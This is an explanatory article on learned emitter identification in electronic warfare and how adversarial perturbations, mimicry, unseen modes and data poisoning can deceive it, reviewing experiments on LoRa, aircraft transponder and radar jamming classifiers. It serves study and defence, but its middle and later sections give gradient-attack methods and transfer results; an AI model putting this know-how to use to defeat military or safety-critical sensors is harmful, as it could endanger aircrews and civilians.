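# Learned emitter identification in electronic warfare and its exposure to deception

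## How militaries identify emitters and where learned models enter

Electronic warfare (EW) is the military use of the radio spectrum to sense, deceive, jam or protect. Much of it depends on emitter identification, which means deciding from a received signal what type of device sent it, or which individual device. An emitter is anything that radiates a radio signal, such as a radar, a radio, a jammer or a drone's control link. A pilot whose aircraft picks up a radar needs to know within seconds whether it belongs to an airport or a missile battery. The equipment on board has to work this out from the signal alone, because a missile crew will not identify themselves.

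For decades, engineers wrote the rules for identifying emitters by hand, and analysts filled in tables of known emitters. Since the late 2010s, armed forces and their suppliers have also been developing learned identifiers, which are models that derive their decision rules from training data. This raises the question of whether an enemy, especially one whose emitters use AI to vary their signals, can deceive these models in ways that would not work on a table.

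### From antenna to warning

Suppose a radar sends pulses ten microseconds long, one every millisecond, and an aircraft flies into its beam. The aircraft's antennas pick up the pulses along with noise and other signals, and a detector marks when the power rises clearly above the background. The receiver measures a few properties of each pulse and stores them in a short record called a pulse descriptor word. *WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025), a paper on sorting radar signals, lists the usual contents as time of arrival, radio frequency, pulse width, amplitude and direction of arrival.

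That list omits the pulse repetition interval, the time between successive pulses from the same radar. It is one of the most informative measurements of a radar, but it can't be taken from a single pulse. The receiver must first work out which pulses belong together, and even two radars complicate this. Suppose one radar's pulses arrive at 0, 1.0 and 2.0 milliseconds, and a second radar with an interval of 1.3 milliseconds adds pulses at 0.5 and 1.8. The gaps in the combined stream are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 milliseconds, none of which matches either radar's interval.

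De-interleaving is the sorting of this stream by source. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026) describes it as the first and most critical stage of processing, because every later step works on its output. According to *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026), conventional sorters look for patterns in frequency, pulse width, interval, power and modulation. Direction also helps, unless two emitters are close together. Sorting is harder when radars deliberately stagger or jitter their intervals, when pulses are lost, and when clutter adds spurious ones.

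The equipment then compares the clean pulse train with the threat library, which stores descriptions of known emitters. Each entry gives values, or ranges of values, for the frequency, pulse width and interval of one emitter in one mode. A match triggers a warning to the operator or a countermeasure, such as jamming or releasing a decoy. In Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, a trade article from the late 2010s, John Thompson, a Northrop Grumman director, said that the vast majority of fielded systems used lookup tables. Dan Kilfoyle of Raytheon described the logic in the same article as "If you see this, then do that."

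### Keeping the library current

The threat library is part of a larger set of files called mission data. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a US manual from 2021 with a recent supplement by the 51st Fighter Wing, defines mission data as the files a processor uses to tell signals apart, warn of threats, target them or trigger countermeasures. The algorithms are in a separate operational flight program that contains no threat-specific data, so a reprogramming centre can change the description of an enemy radar without changing the code. In the 51st Fighter Wing, reprogramming covers radar warning receivers, jamming pods, countermeasure dispensers and expendable decoys.

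Intelligence agencies supply much of the content through a shared database, which also describes friendly, neutral and civilian emitters because the equipment must recognise those too. To find changes, analysts use what the manual calls flagging. Software compares newly collected signals with the known parameters and marks any that fall outside set limits, or it runs the new parameters through a model of an EW system to find out how that system would respond. Other analysts then judge whether the unusual signal is a real mode of the enemy's radar. The reprogramming centre starts work without waiting for their judgement. It may also conclude that new tactics or hardware would work better than new data, or that no change is needed.

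How long reprogramming takes depends on its priority. In combat, the goal is to release a change within 24 hours of validating the need for it. In a crisis, the goal is to get it to flying units within 72 hours. Routine updates generally come out about every 18 months, and the 51st Fighter Wing allows up to 120 days after a routine notice is posted to reprogram all its aircraft. These are targets, and actual times may differ. The Air Force evidently wants to go faster. Colonel Larry Fenner, commander of its only spectrum warfare wing, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had toured a trade show looking for tools to automate the work but was "not sold yet" (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the service reactivated a squadron in April 2025 to support mission data reprogramming and respond more quickly to changes in the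 spectrum.

### Type, individual and allegiance

People use "identify" for three tasks, and they often quote a result about one as if it applied to the others. A library match determines the emitter's type, for example a particular model of radar in its tracking mode, but not which of perhaps forty radars of that model is transmitting.

Specific emitter identification (SEI) distinguishes individual transmitters by small hardware imperfections that differ even between transmitters of the same model. An intelligence analyst could use it to follow one radar from site to site. It might also expose an impostor, since White and colleagues suggest that SEI could detect emissions that do not fit the expected characteristics of a known emitter. The Department of the Air Force defines SEI as picking out a particular emitter "or class of emitters", while Haigh's lecture slides, *Cognitive RF Systems*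 (2026), show classification, specific emitter identification and anomaly detection as separate functions. The narrower sense, identifying an individual emitter, is the useful one here.

Commanders have to infer an emitter's allegiance from several clues together, because neither its type nor its individual identity is enough to establish it. An F-35's mission data files help with this. The United States sells its own radars abroad, and the Air Force keeps a separate data category for these exports. In Aviation Today, Thompson gives the example of an air traffic control radar that serves both hostile military aircraft and airliners.

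Armed forces also use a cooperative method, identification friend or foe, in which one side transmits a coded question and a friend's transponder returns the correct coded answer. A missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because neutral aircraft do not know the code and a friend's transponder may have failed. The system relies on the code for protection. Deceiving a learned model into mistaking one radar for another does not break that code, so evidence about learned identifiers does not apply to this system.

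### Where an RF fingerprint comes from

A transmitter's RF fingerprint is the pattern of imperfections that distinguishes it from other transmitters. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) traces these imperfections through the circuit of an ordinary wireless device. The oscillator that generates the carrier wave runs slightly off its nominal frequency (frequency offset), and its phase fluctuates (phase noise). The transmitter builds its signal from two branches, in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q), which should have equal gain and a phase difference of exactly a quarter of a cycle. In real circuits, the gains differ slightly and the phase difference is slightly off. The power amplifier then distorts the signal's amplitude and phase by an amount that depends on how strong the signal is at that instant. Manufacturers tolerate these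 imperfections because a receiver can compensate for them and still read the message.

The trouble is that the fingerprint never arrives alone. Zhang and colleagues write the received signal as

$$y(t) = R\big(h(\tau,t) * F(x(t))\big) + n(t)$$

where $x$ is the signal the designer intended, $F$ the distortion by the transmitter, $h$ the effect of the path through the air with its reflections (the star denotes convolution), $R$ the distortion by the receiver's own imperfect parts, and $n$ noise. SEI is after $F$ but has only $y$ to work with. Anything in $h$ or $R$ that happens to go along with one transmitter in the training recordings can pass for a fingerprint.

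$F$ is not constant either. Oscillators drift with temperature, and a seven-month study cited in the survey found that a device's frequency offset changes quickly after power-on, although its average stayed fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise removing the offset before training, even though it is one of the easiest features to measure.

Most published work uses cheap civilian radios, so the results probably overstate how well the method would work on military transmitters. Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *The RFML Ecosystem*, point out that better hardware distorts less, so military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than household devices. White and colleagues, a group that includes Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, came somewhat closer to the military case by sending radar-like pulses from twelve software-defined radios in an echo-free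 chamber. A ResNet neural network told the twelve apart with a macro-F1 score above 0.98 (1 is perfect) when the signal was 25 decibels above the noise. At 10 decibels, the score fell to 0.71 for a plain pulse and 0.57 for a frequency-swept one. At 0 decibels, where signal and noise are equally strong, its performance was close to guessing.

All twelve radios came from a single batch, which made the task harder than usual, but other design choices made it easier. The experimenters deliberately set the radios' analogue filters narrow, so that the swept pulse ran past the filters' edges, where individual units differ most. The training and test pulses also came from the same receiver channel in the same session. The dataset includes recordings from a second day, other channels and heated transmitters, but White and colleagues have not yet reported how well a model trained without these recordings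 performs on them.

### Why fixed libraries are under strain

A library can contain only what somebody has recorded, obtained or inferred. Armed forces have long exploited this with wartime reserve modes, which are ways of operating an emitter that they don't use in peacetime so that an enemy cannot record them. When a war begins, the enemy's library has no entry for such a mode, and reprogramming can start only after somebody notices it.

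Reserve modes used to be scarce, but a software-defined emitter can add them without a hardware change because its waveforms come from code. Thompson concluded in Aviation Today that forces could no longer rely solely on predefined threat databases. Identification can also fail before a signal is compared with the library. White and colleagues note that conventional sorting fails when a radar changes its parameters from pulse to pulse, and that one software-defined platform could imitate several radars at once. Emitters can also imitate neutral ones. Even a 24-hour update is slow against such an opponent. Haigh writes in a set of slides, "Rare modes may be lethal before we have multiple observations."

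### What a learned identifier replaces

The US defence research agency DARPA set out the case for learning in its Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems (RFMLS) programme, since completed. DARPA's *RFMLS* page contrasts image and speech recognition, which had moved from hand-made features to learning from large datasets, with radio systems, which engineers still designed from idealised equations about hardware and surroundings. The programme had four tasks: recognising a transmitter by its fingerprint, having a transmitter learn to modify its waveforms to strengthen its own fingerprint, picking out the important signals in a wide band, and tuning the receiver to find more of them. Aviation Today lists BAE Systems, Expedition Technologies, Northeastern University, Teledyne and SRI as contractors. The programme's manager said that in an early trial, a neural network that identified a signal's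 modulation beat traditional methods at every noise level.

DARPA wanted to strengthen a friendly radio's fingerprint so that the radio could prove its identity. This works only if a sender can control part of its own fingerprint, and somebody who wanted to copy another transmitter's fingerprint would need the same ability.

In older fingerprinting, a specialist chooses which features of a signal to measure, and a classifier matches the measurements against known emitters. Hiles and Ahmad (2025), in *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, call fingerprinting learned only when the model also takes over the choice of features, which excludes trained classifiers that use hand-picked ones. The distinction matters because the hand-picked features are the part a human can inspect.

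Models that sort pulses or name a radar's type can work on pulse descriptor words, which hold about five numbers each. Models for fingerprinting usually take either the raw I and Q samples of the waveform or a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's energy spreads over frequency and time. Raw samples contain far more data than descriptor words. White and colleagues, for example, store each pulse as 8,192 complex samples. This difference seems likely to affect deception, because an enemy altering five measured quantities has few choices and each change shows up in a number that analysts understand, while thousands of samples leave much more room for changes nobody would notice.

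Militaries want learned identifiers mostly for their speed and their ability to cover more emitters. Hiles and Ahmad, who work for BAE Systems, acknowledge that hand-built fingerprinting can be effective and fully explainable. But they say specialists have to redo it for each new kind of emitter, which is slow and very expensive, while a trained model can take in new recordings. They also say learned models are more accurate in noise and can automatically group unknown emitters into a fingerprint library. They demonstrate their framework on real signals from digital mobile radios, drone links and ship-tracking transmissions received by satellites. None of these signals comes from a hostile radar, and such recordings are hard to get. Chris Rappa, also of BAE, had told Aviation Today years earlier that "there is not a giant repository of data on unknown radars."

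How well current models work outside the laboratory is less clear than some summaries suggest. *Deep Learning for Specific Emitter Identification in Modern Electronic Warfare* (Karahan and Battal, 2026), a review from Turkey's National Defence University, states in its abstract that accuracy falls from over 96% in controlled laboratories to about 50% under real-world conditions, but its own table does not support this. The one field experiment in the table, with fifteen classes of radio, achieved 96.16% accuracy, and a method trained on a tenth of the usual data achieved 84.80%. The only figure near 50% is the 55% to which a deliberate attack reduced one model's accuracy, which reflects deception rather than ordinary field conditions.

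Some designers want to go further and build cognitive EW systems, which sense, decide and learn from the results during a mission. Haigh presents this as a spectrum that starts with plain lookup, and she recommends moving along it in small steps. One of her suggestions is to train a deep network before the mission, freeze it, and retrain only a small final stage in flight, because deep networks cannot learn from a single example.

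### Unfamiliar conditions and unfamiliar emitters

A learned identifier can fail without enemy action because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. As the equation above shows, this shift can come from a new path through the air, a different receiver or a warmer transmitter. White and colleagues warn that a model may learn artefacts of the receiver or recording session instead of the emitter's characteristics, and Hiles and Ahmad mention models that learn the noise in a recording. Such a model scores well as long as the test data contain the same artefacts or noise. Anyone attributing a drop in accuracy to an attack has to rule out distribution shift first.

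Emitters that were never in the training set cause a separate problem. A standard classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ emitters it was trained on and turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

then picks the largest. The probabilities add up to one whatever the input, so an unknown radar always receives the name of a known one. A table with limits does not have this defect, because a signal outside every entry simply finds no match.

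Open-set recognition restores the option of answering "unknown". Zhang and colleagues describe several methods. A model can reject a signal when the highest probability it assigns to any known emitter falls below a threshold, use an extra output for unknown emitters, or measure how far a new fingerprint lies from all the stored ones. According to Hiles and Ahmad, the vast majority of research still assumes a closed set of emitters. Many published accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to performance on a battlefield with many new emitters.

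### Four ways to defeat an identifier, and when it matters

An enemy can change an emitter's behaviour by switching to a frequency, pulse interval or waveform that the other side has not seen before. Wartime reserve modes are the classic example of this old method, but an emitter that learns can also choose its changes in response to events. Switching to unseen signals works against libraries of known signals and may work equally well against a learned model of emitter types. Specific emitter identification (SEI) should hold up better because the hardware stays the same, but only if the model has learned features that stay the same when the waveform changes.

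Mimicry means making one transmitter's signal resemble another's. A software-defined radio can fool a library by copying the parameters in the other transmitter's entry. To fool SEI, the mimic must also reproduce that transmitter's imperfections and hide its own. White and colleagues think fingerprints "may be difficult to replicate or spoof", and Hiles and Ahmad also call spoofing them difficult. The baseline experiments in BladeSEI include no impostor, so they do not test how difficult spoofing is.

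An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a signal, computed to make a model misidentify the emitter while the radar or radio still works. It has no close counterpart against a table of parameter ranges, where the result changes only if a measured parameter crosses a limit. If learned identifiers have brought a new kind of weakness into EW, it is most likely their vulnerability to these perturbations.

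The enemy can also corrupt the training data, by tampering with a dataset or by transmitting misleading signals while the other side is recording. Libraries can be corrupted in the same ways, which is partly why the Air Force asks analysts whether a new signal is a true mode. But someone can find and delete a false library entry, whereas a false training example affects a model's weights in ways that are hard to trace. A system that retrains in flight may have no analyst checking new signals before it learns from them.

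Reliance on a learned model gives the enemy an advantage only if the model has a weakness that an emitter library lacks, the enemy can exploit it, and doing so harms the user. A radar that evades a learned identifier by switching to a previously unseen waveform would have evaded the library too, so the model has added no weakness. A learned model can even do better than a library, as when specific emitter identification (SEI) catches a mimic that matches a library entry perfectly.

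An attack that works in the laboratory is most likely to fall short in the field because the enemy has limited access to the receiver and its model. The enemy controls only its own transmitter, so any signal it computes must pass through its imperfect amplifier, the air and the receiver's filters before reaching the model. It will usually also lack the model and the training data. It cannot read the model's output, though it may notice whether jamming starts.

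The consequences of an error depend on which task has gone wrong. If the equipment mistakes one radar for another of the same type, the pilot still gets the right warning and the jammer still uses the right technique, but an analyst may miscount missile batteries. If it mistakes a missile radar for a civilian one, the aircraft could be shot down unless another sensor or the crew catches the error in time.

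## Attacks computed on recorded and simulated signals

Much of the evidence that a tiny change to a signal can defeat a learned identifier comes from experiments run entirely on a computer. Researchers record or simulate signals, train a model to identify the emitters, alter the stored signals and count the model's errors, without transmitting the altered signals. This keeps the experiments inexpensive and lets researchers decide exactly how much the attacker knows about the target.

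### Why a chosen change does more harm than noise

Every receiver adds noise, so a useful model must tolerate a little of it, and the models in these studies do. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* that their perturbations ruined accuracy, while random noise of the same strength hardly changed it. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, also found that noise caused no major drop. Both groups worked with LoRa, a technology for cheap radios that send small amounts of data over long distances.

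A simple case explains the difference. Suppose a model scores a signal by multiplying each of its $n$ numbers by a weight and adding up the results:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Suppose all the weights have the same size $w$, some positive and some negative, and someone changes each of the $n$ numbers in the signal by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the directions of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel and the score moves by roughly $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score moves by $\varepsilon w n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as far for the same power. The radar-like pulses that White and colleagues recorded contain 8,192 complex samples, or 16,384 numbers, so the matched changes would move the score 128 times as far. Random noise would need about 16,000 times as much power to have the same effect.

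This explanation comes from work on photographs by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, and it is only a rough guide because real networks are not linear. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) attacked a network that takes in 256 numbers, for which the argument above would give the attacker an advantage of 24 decibels over noise. They measured 8 decibels, a factor of about six in power. But input size did have the expected effect. Of three networks that differed only in input length, the one with the longest input was the most accurate on almost clean signals and the least accurate under strong attack. This supports the suspicion that raw samples give an enemy more opportunity to deceive a network than the handful of numbers in a pulse descriptor word.

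Fingerprinting models have an additional problem because the distortions they measure are tiny. According to *Gauge-Invariant Bilinear Deep Unfolding for Cross-Domain Specific Emitter Identification* (2026), the distortions that come from the transmitter itself are 25 to 40 decibels below its carrier, or between about 1/300 and 1/10,000 of the carrier's power. A perturbation as large as the fingerprint can therefore be negligible compared with the signal.

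### Finding the right change

To choose the signs, an attacker has to know how the model's error responds to each number in the signal. Training already involves a similar calculation. A loss function $J$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce it. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and works out how $J$ changes with the signal $x$. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, then takes a single step:

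$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x;\theta), y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct emitter, and $\nabla_x J$ lists the slope of the error with respect to each number in the signal. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every number moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces $y$ with that emitter and subtracts the step.

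The slopes are accurate only close to the original signal, so an attack that takes a single step can fail. Projected gradient descent, the iterative form of the method, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slopes each time, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds a set limit. It usually causes more errors for the same perturbation power but takes longer to compute.

Both methods need a new perturbation for every signal. An attacker who wants to disturb somebody else's transmission can't compute one in time, because the signal is already on its way to the receiver. A universal perturbation avoids this problem by using one pattern for all inputs. The attacker adjusts the pattern on a collection of signals until it causes errors on most of them. The attacker can then add it to signals that were not in the collection, although it needs more power than a perturbation computed for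 a specific signal.

All of these methods need a model to take the slopes from. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model and its data. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has either the model or the data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, so it trains a substitute model on its own recordings and relies on the perturbation also working against the target, which researchers call transfer. Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Flowers and colleagues cite an earlier "black-box" attack in which the attacker had the entire training dataset.

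### How small is small?

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the power of the perturbation, $P_v$, with that of the signal, $P_x$, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_v}{P_x}$$

At −30 decibels, the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so the perturbation typically changes the waveform by about 3% of the signal's amplitude. At −20 decibels, the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power, and at 0 decibels the two have equal power.

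This ratio compares powers at the receiver, not at the transmitters. If an emitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, both weaken equally on the way, so the ratio at the receiver is close to what it was at the antenna. If a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, its distance matters. In free space and with identical antennas, a transmitter ten times as far from the receiver as the emitter needs a hundred times the power it would need at the emitter's distance. To reach −30 decibels, it would need a tenth of the emitter's power.

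### Ten LoRa transmitters

Ma and colleagues ran one of the most thorough studies of this kind. Ten LoRa devices transmitted to a software-defined receiver two metres away in an office, with nothing in between. The researchers recorded 36,000 packets from each device over four days and used them to train a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, and two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU), which process a signal step by step. All three identified the right device more than 92% of the time on recordings from various days.

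An attacker with full knowledge of the convolutional network used projected gradient descent at −30 decibels to cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten devices. The wrong answers were spread over all ten devices. The paper also reports a 96.2% success rate for the same attack at −54 decibels. This is hard to reconcile with the 94.8% at −30 decibels, where the perturbation is about 250 times as powerful. The −30 decibel result is probably safer to quote because the paper gives a full breakdown of it by device.

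It took much more power to make the network attribute packets to a particular device. When Ma and colleagues chose device seven as the target, the network attributed 21.3% of packets to it at −30 decibels, 71.6% at −25 decibels and 98.9% at −5 decibels. If the test set included equal numbers of packets from every device, including device seven, the network would have attributed about 10% to device seven without any attack, so the weakest attack had little effect. The strongest attack also worked with other devices as the target, but a perturbation at −5 decibels has nearly a third of the signal's power and is no longer subtle.

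This difference would matter in war. To stop an analyst from following a radar from site to site, an enemy needs only to have it misidentified as any other radar, but making it pass for a specific one requires the more demanding attack.

### Why universal attacks level off at 90%

Universal perturbations were less effective than those computed for each packet at the same power. With full knowledge of the target and at −40 decibels, universal perturbations fooled the LSTM about 80% of the time and the GRU about 60%, while per-packet perturbations fooled both close to 100% of the time. Raising the power increased the success rate of universal perturbations to 90% but no further.

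A strong universal pattern swamps whatever signal it is added to, so the network gives every packet the same name, no matter which device sent it. Packets that really came from the named device still count as correct, so with $K$ equally active devices the ceiling on the attack's success rate is $1 - 1/K$, or 90% for ten devices. At that ceiling the network has failed completely, since its answer no longer contains any information about the sender. However, the attacker has not chosen which name comes out, and an operator might well notice ten transmitters apparently turning into one.

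### What "almost no knowledge" includes

The most worrying result from Ma and colleagues' study is that 81.7% of packets were misclassified even though the attacker had almost no prior knowledge of the target. They reached this figure in stages, which show what the attacker had and what it lacked.

The first restriction was that the attacker had no access to the target's data or model. At −30 decibels, a universal perturbation still fooled the LSTM 88.2% of the time. But the attacker had made its own recordings of the same ten devices, and its substitute network was a slightly smaller version of the target. Substitutes of a different type did worse. Success rates stayed close to the 90% ceiling when perturbations were transferred between the two recurrent types, but fell to 49.4% in the worst pairing of a recurrent substitute with a convolutional target.

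A pattern's age did not seem to matter, since one from late summer 2022 worked about as well on recordings from around the following New Year. The researchers also simulated an attacker who can add the pattern only after detecting the start of a packet, and so misses the beginning. This weakened the attack, but more power made up for most of the loss.

The final test combined all these handicaps. The substitute was a GRU trained on the first ten devices, the target was a convolutional network trained on ten others, the pattern started late, and the test recordings came from three new days. With the perturbation at −18 decibels, the target misidentified 81.7% of packets (80.5% in the paper's conclusion), compared with about 0.4% for noise of the same power. A perturbation at that level has about 1/63 of the signal's power, roughly 16 times as much as one at −30 decibels.

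This result is impressive, but the attacker knew more than "almost no knowledge" suggests. It knew the radio protocol, and the network works on the opening sequence of each packet, which the protocol makes the same for all devices. The attacker's substitute network used the same signal processing as the target. Half of the first group of devices and all of the second were the same model of board, and both groups transmitted to the same type of receiver. Anybody can look up a protocol for commercial sensors, but an enemy would have to guess or steal the equivalent facts about a military warning receiver.

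Sagduyu and Erpek give another reason to doubt that attacks transfer automatically between models. They trained one classifier to tell LoRa devices apart and another to separate legitimate devices from rogue ones. A perturbation computed for one classifier was less effective against the other, by an amount that depended on which one was the target. A perturbation computed for both classifiers fooled both. An attacker who has copies of all the models can therefore fool several of them with one transmission, but an attacker who knows about only one may have trouble fooling the rest.

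### The perturbation never passed through a receiver

In the LoRa study, Ma and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the network's input, after the receiver had captured the packet, synchronised with it, scaled it, corrected its frequency and turned it into a spectrogram designed to suppress the effects of the path through the air. They say they chose this to represent the worst case.

Their PSR therefore compares two sets of numbers inside a processed picture. It is not the ratio of two transmitted powers, and there is no simple way to convert it into one. They add the processed perturbation to the processed signal, but spectrograms generally do not add this way, because overlapping signals can reinforce or cancel each other. The study does not establish which waveform, if any, would produce the required pattern inside the receiver, or how much power it would take. The test of the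 late-starting attacker, which used stored recordings, does not establish this either.

### Twenty aircraft transponders

*Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Specific Emitter Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (Sun and colleagues, 2022), from China's National University of Defense Technology and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, used signals closer to military ones. They were pulses from 20 civil aircraft at 1090 megahertz, the frequency on which aircraft transponders reply to air traffic radars. The pulses were less than a microsecond long, and most were more than 30 decibels above the noise. A ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network adapted to raw I and Q samples, identified the right aircraft 99.52% of the time.

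At −32 decibels, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to 61.72%, projected gradient descent to 51.20%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack to 51.36%. At −25 decibels, with five times the power, accuracy was below 10%. White noise of the same strength reduced accuracy much less. These PSR values are ratios of the energy in two waveforms, which makes them closer to a measure of transmitted power than the values in the LoRa study, so the two sets of results can't be compared by decibel level.

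The averages combine very different results for individual aircraft. At −32 decibels, the network still recognised one aircraft almost every time but misidentified four others on every test pulse. These individual results are rough, because the test set held a tenth of 6,267 pulses, or about thirty per aircraft. Still, an enemy using such a perturbation could not assume it would hide all its radars equally well.

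Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 simulated radios that had very slight hardware differences. The network failed at even lower perturbation power, which they attributed to the differences being so slight. If they are right, good military transmitters, which are already harder to fingerprint because their imperfections are smaller, would also be easier to disguise.

Sun and colleagues describe an attack in which an unregistered device adds a perturbation to its own signal before transmission and so passes for a legitimate one. In their experiment, however, they added perturbations to pulses that a receiver had already captured, all from the 20 aircraft that the network had learned to recognise. The experiment therefore tests whether perturbations make the network confuse known emitters with each other, and omits the fingerprint that an impostor's own amplifier would add. The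 paper calls the attacks black-box at one point, but they use gradients of the target network itself, which makes them white-box by the usual definition.

### From an altered picture back to a radar pulse

Many models for radar signals do not work on samples at all. The software converts the signal into a coloured spectrogram, and an image classifier does the rest. An attacker can easily alter such a picture, but a radar can't transmit a picture. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, tried to solve this problem. (This is a different Ma, at the Beijing Institute of Technology.)

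The short-time Fourier transform cuts a signal into overlapping pieces and calculates a complex number for each piece and frequency. The picture shows only the magnitude of that number. Many different complex numbers have the same magnitude, so nobody can work backwards from an altered picture to a unique signal.

The solution is to alter the complex numbers from which the picture is drawn. At each step, the method draws the picture from the current numbers and runs the classifier on it. It then applies the chain rule through the pixels to calculate how the error depends on the real and imaginary parts, and adjusts those parts. Because the method keeps the complex numbers, an inverse transform can turn them into a waveform, and subtracting the original signal leaves the perturbation. However, the pieces of the signal overlap, so an arbitrary set of altered numbers may not correspond exactly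 to any actual signal. In that case, the inverse transform gives a waveform whose picture only approximates the intended one. It is also difficult to keep the change small in both the waveform and its time-frequency form. Wang (2024) used an inequality between the energies of the two forms to limit perturbations against signal detectors.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues tested their attack on three simulated radar waveforms: a Barker code, which flips the phase in a fixed pattern; a Costas code, which hops between frequencies; and a linear frequency sweep. The test therefore involves recognising waveforms, which is closer to identifying an emitter's type than to fingerprinting. When the attacker had the target network, the attack fooled it 80 to 100% of the time. When the attacker used one of five substitute networks against four smaller networks of the kind that might run on mobile equipment, the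 attack succeeded 20 to 67% of the time.

Many of the transfer rates in this study, including those for a companion attack that alters only the picture, are at or very near 66.7%. With three waveforms, that is the rate to expect if the network gave every signal the same label, just as 90% was the ceiling with ten LoRa devices. The paper does not offer this explanation, and a few of the rates are higher, so it can't explain all of them. But if it is mostly right, the attack often left the target network useless without giving the attacker any control over its output.

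The results also give little information about power. The researchers limited the change in each pixel for the picture attack and reported the average change in the picture for the waveform attack. Neither measure can be interpreted as a PSR. They compared the altered and original signals by eye and did not check whether a radar could still detect targets with the altered pulse. They acknowledge that they used only simulated data.

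### What noise, timing and frequency errors do

Flowers and colleagues had already tried in 2019 to measure how effective such an attack remains with a realistic receiver. They studied modulation classification, which means recognising the scheme a radio uses to encode its data, so their results do not apply directly to emitter identification. They also distinguished three kinds of attack that later studies often conflate. In the first, the attacker has direct access to the classifier's input and alters the signal there. In the second, the attacker protects its own transmission by sending the perturbation with the signal, so the air and the receiver affect both. In the third, one transmitter provides cover for another, which is harder because the two signals may not line up.

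They tested the first two, always with full knowledge of the target. For the second they simulated the channel in software, so their "over the air" results do not come from real transmissions. With direct access and a PSR of −10 decibels, a one-step attack pushed the accuracy of a classifier for eleven modulations below chance. The simulated channel weakened the attacks. If the receiver cut the signal into pieces four samples later than the attacker had assumed, accuracy under one attack rose by 20%. An error of 0.1% of the sample rate in estimating the signal's frequency raised accuracy by about 10%. Such errors are normal for a receiver listening to somebody else's signal without knowing when or where it will appear.

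Noise usually helped the classifier too. For the simplest modulation, a perturbation that worked nearly every time on a clean signal failed in a fifth of cases when the signal was only 10 decibels above the noise. This appears to contradict *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023), an earlier paper from the group behind the LoRa study, in which noisy signals were easier to attack. In that paper, projected gradient descent fooled a GRU 42.2% of the time when the signal was 50 decibels above the noise and 91.3% of the time at 20 decibels. The likely explanation is that the noise enters at different stages. An attacker with direct access can compute the perturbation for the noisy signal the model will receive, which the noise has already brought closer to a wrong answer. In the simulated channel, the noise is added after the perturbation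 and can partly cancel its effect.

Flowers and colleagues also measured how much the perturbation interferes with the attacker's own message at the friendly receiver. With the simplest modulation, the sender could make up for a fairly strong perturbation by transmitting with about 2 decibels more power. With a denser modulation that carries four bits per symbol, a perturbation at −4 decibels corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise. Later researchers have often skipped this check. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) lists several studies of attacks on fingerprinting that mainly reported how often the classifier failed and did not consider bit errors. For a radar, which usually has no message to protect, the corresponding harm would be poorer detection of targets.

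### An attack designed for a radar receiver

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent study, reverses the usual roles. The radar uses a neural network to recognise the type of jamming it faces, and the jammer is designed to make the network misclassify it. The jammer sends back delayed copies of the radar's pulse to create false targets. Its perturbation must mislead the network without spoiling those false targets.

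Since military recordings are secret, the researchers simulated ten types of jamming, with 1,000 signals of each. They trained nine networks, each of which recognised more than 98% of the unaltered signals. Their attack addresses the weaknesses that Flowers and colleagues found. While computing the perturbation, it shifts the signal in time, rotates its phase or adds noise, and averages the slopes over these versions so that the result does not depend on one alignment. It also cuts the signal into segments and distorts each one separately, which makes the perturbation less specific to the substitute network.

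Perturbations computed for one network fooled the other eight 67.01% of the time on average, compared with 56.65% for the best earlier method. The average was 76.85% when perturbations computed for convolutional networks were used against recurrent networks, but only 42.55% when those computed for recurrent networks were used against transformers, which relate all parts of a signal to each other. All the networks appear to have been trained on the same simulated dataset. A jammer would rarely have the radar's training data, so an attacker working from its own recordings would probably succeed less often.

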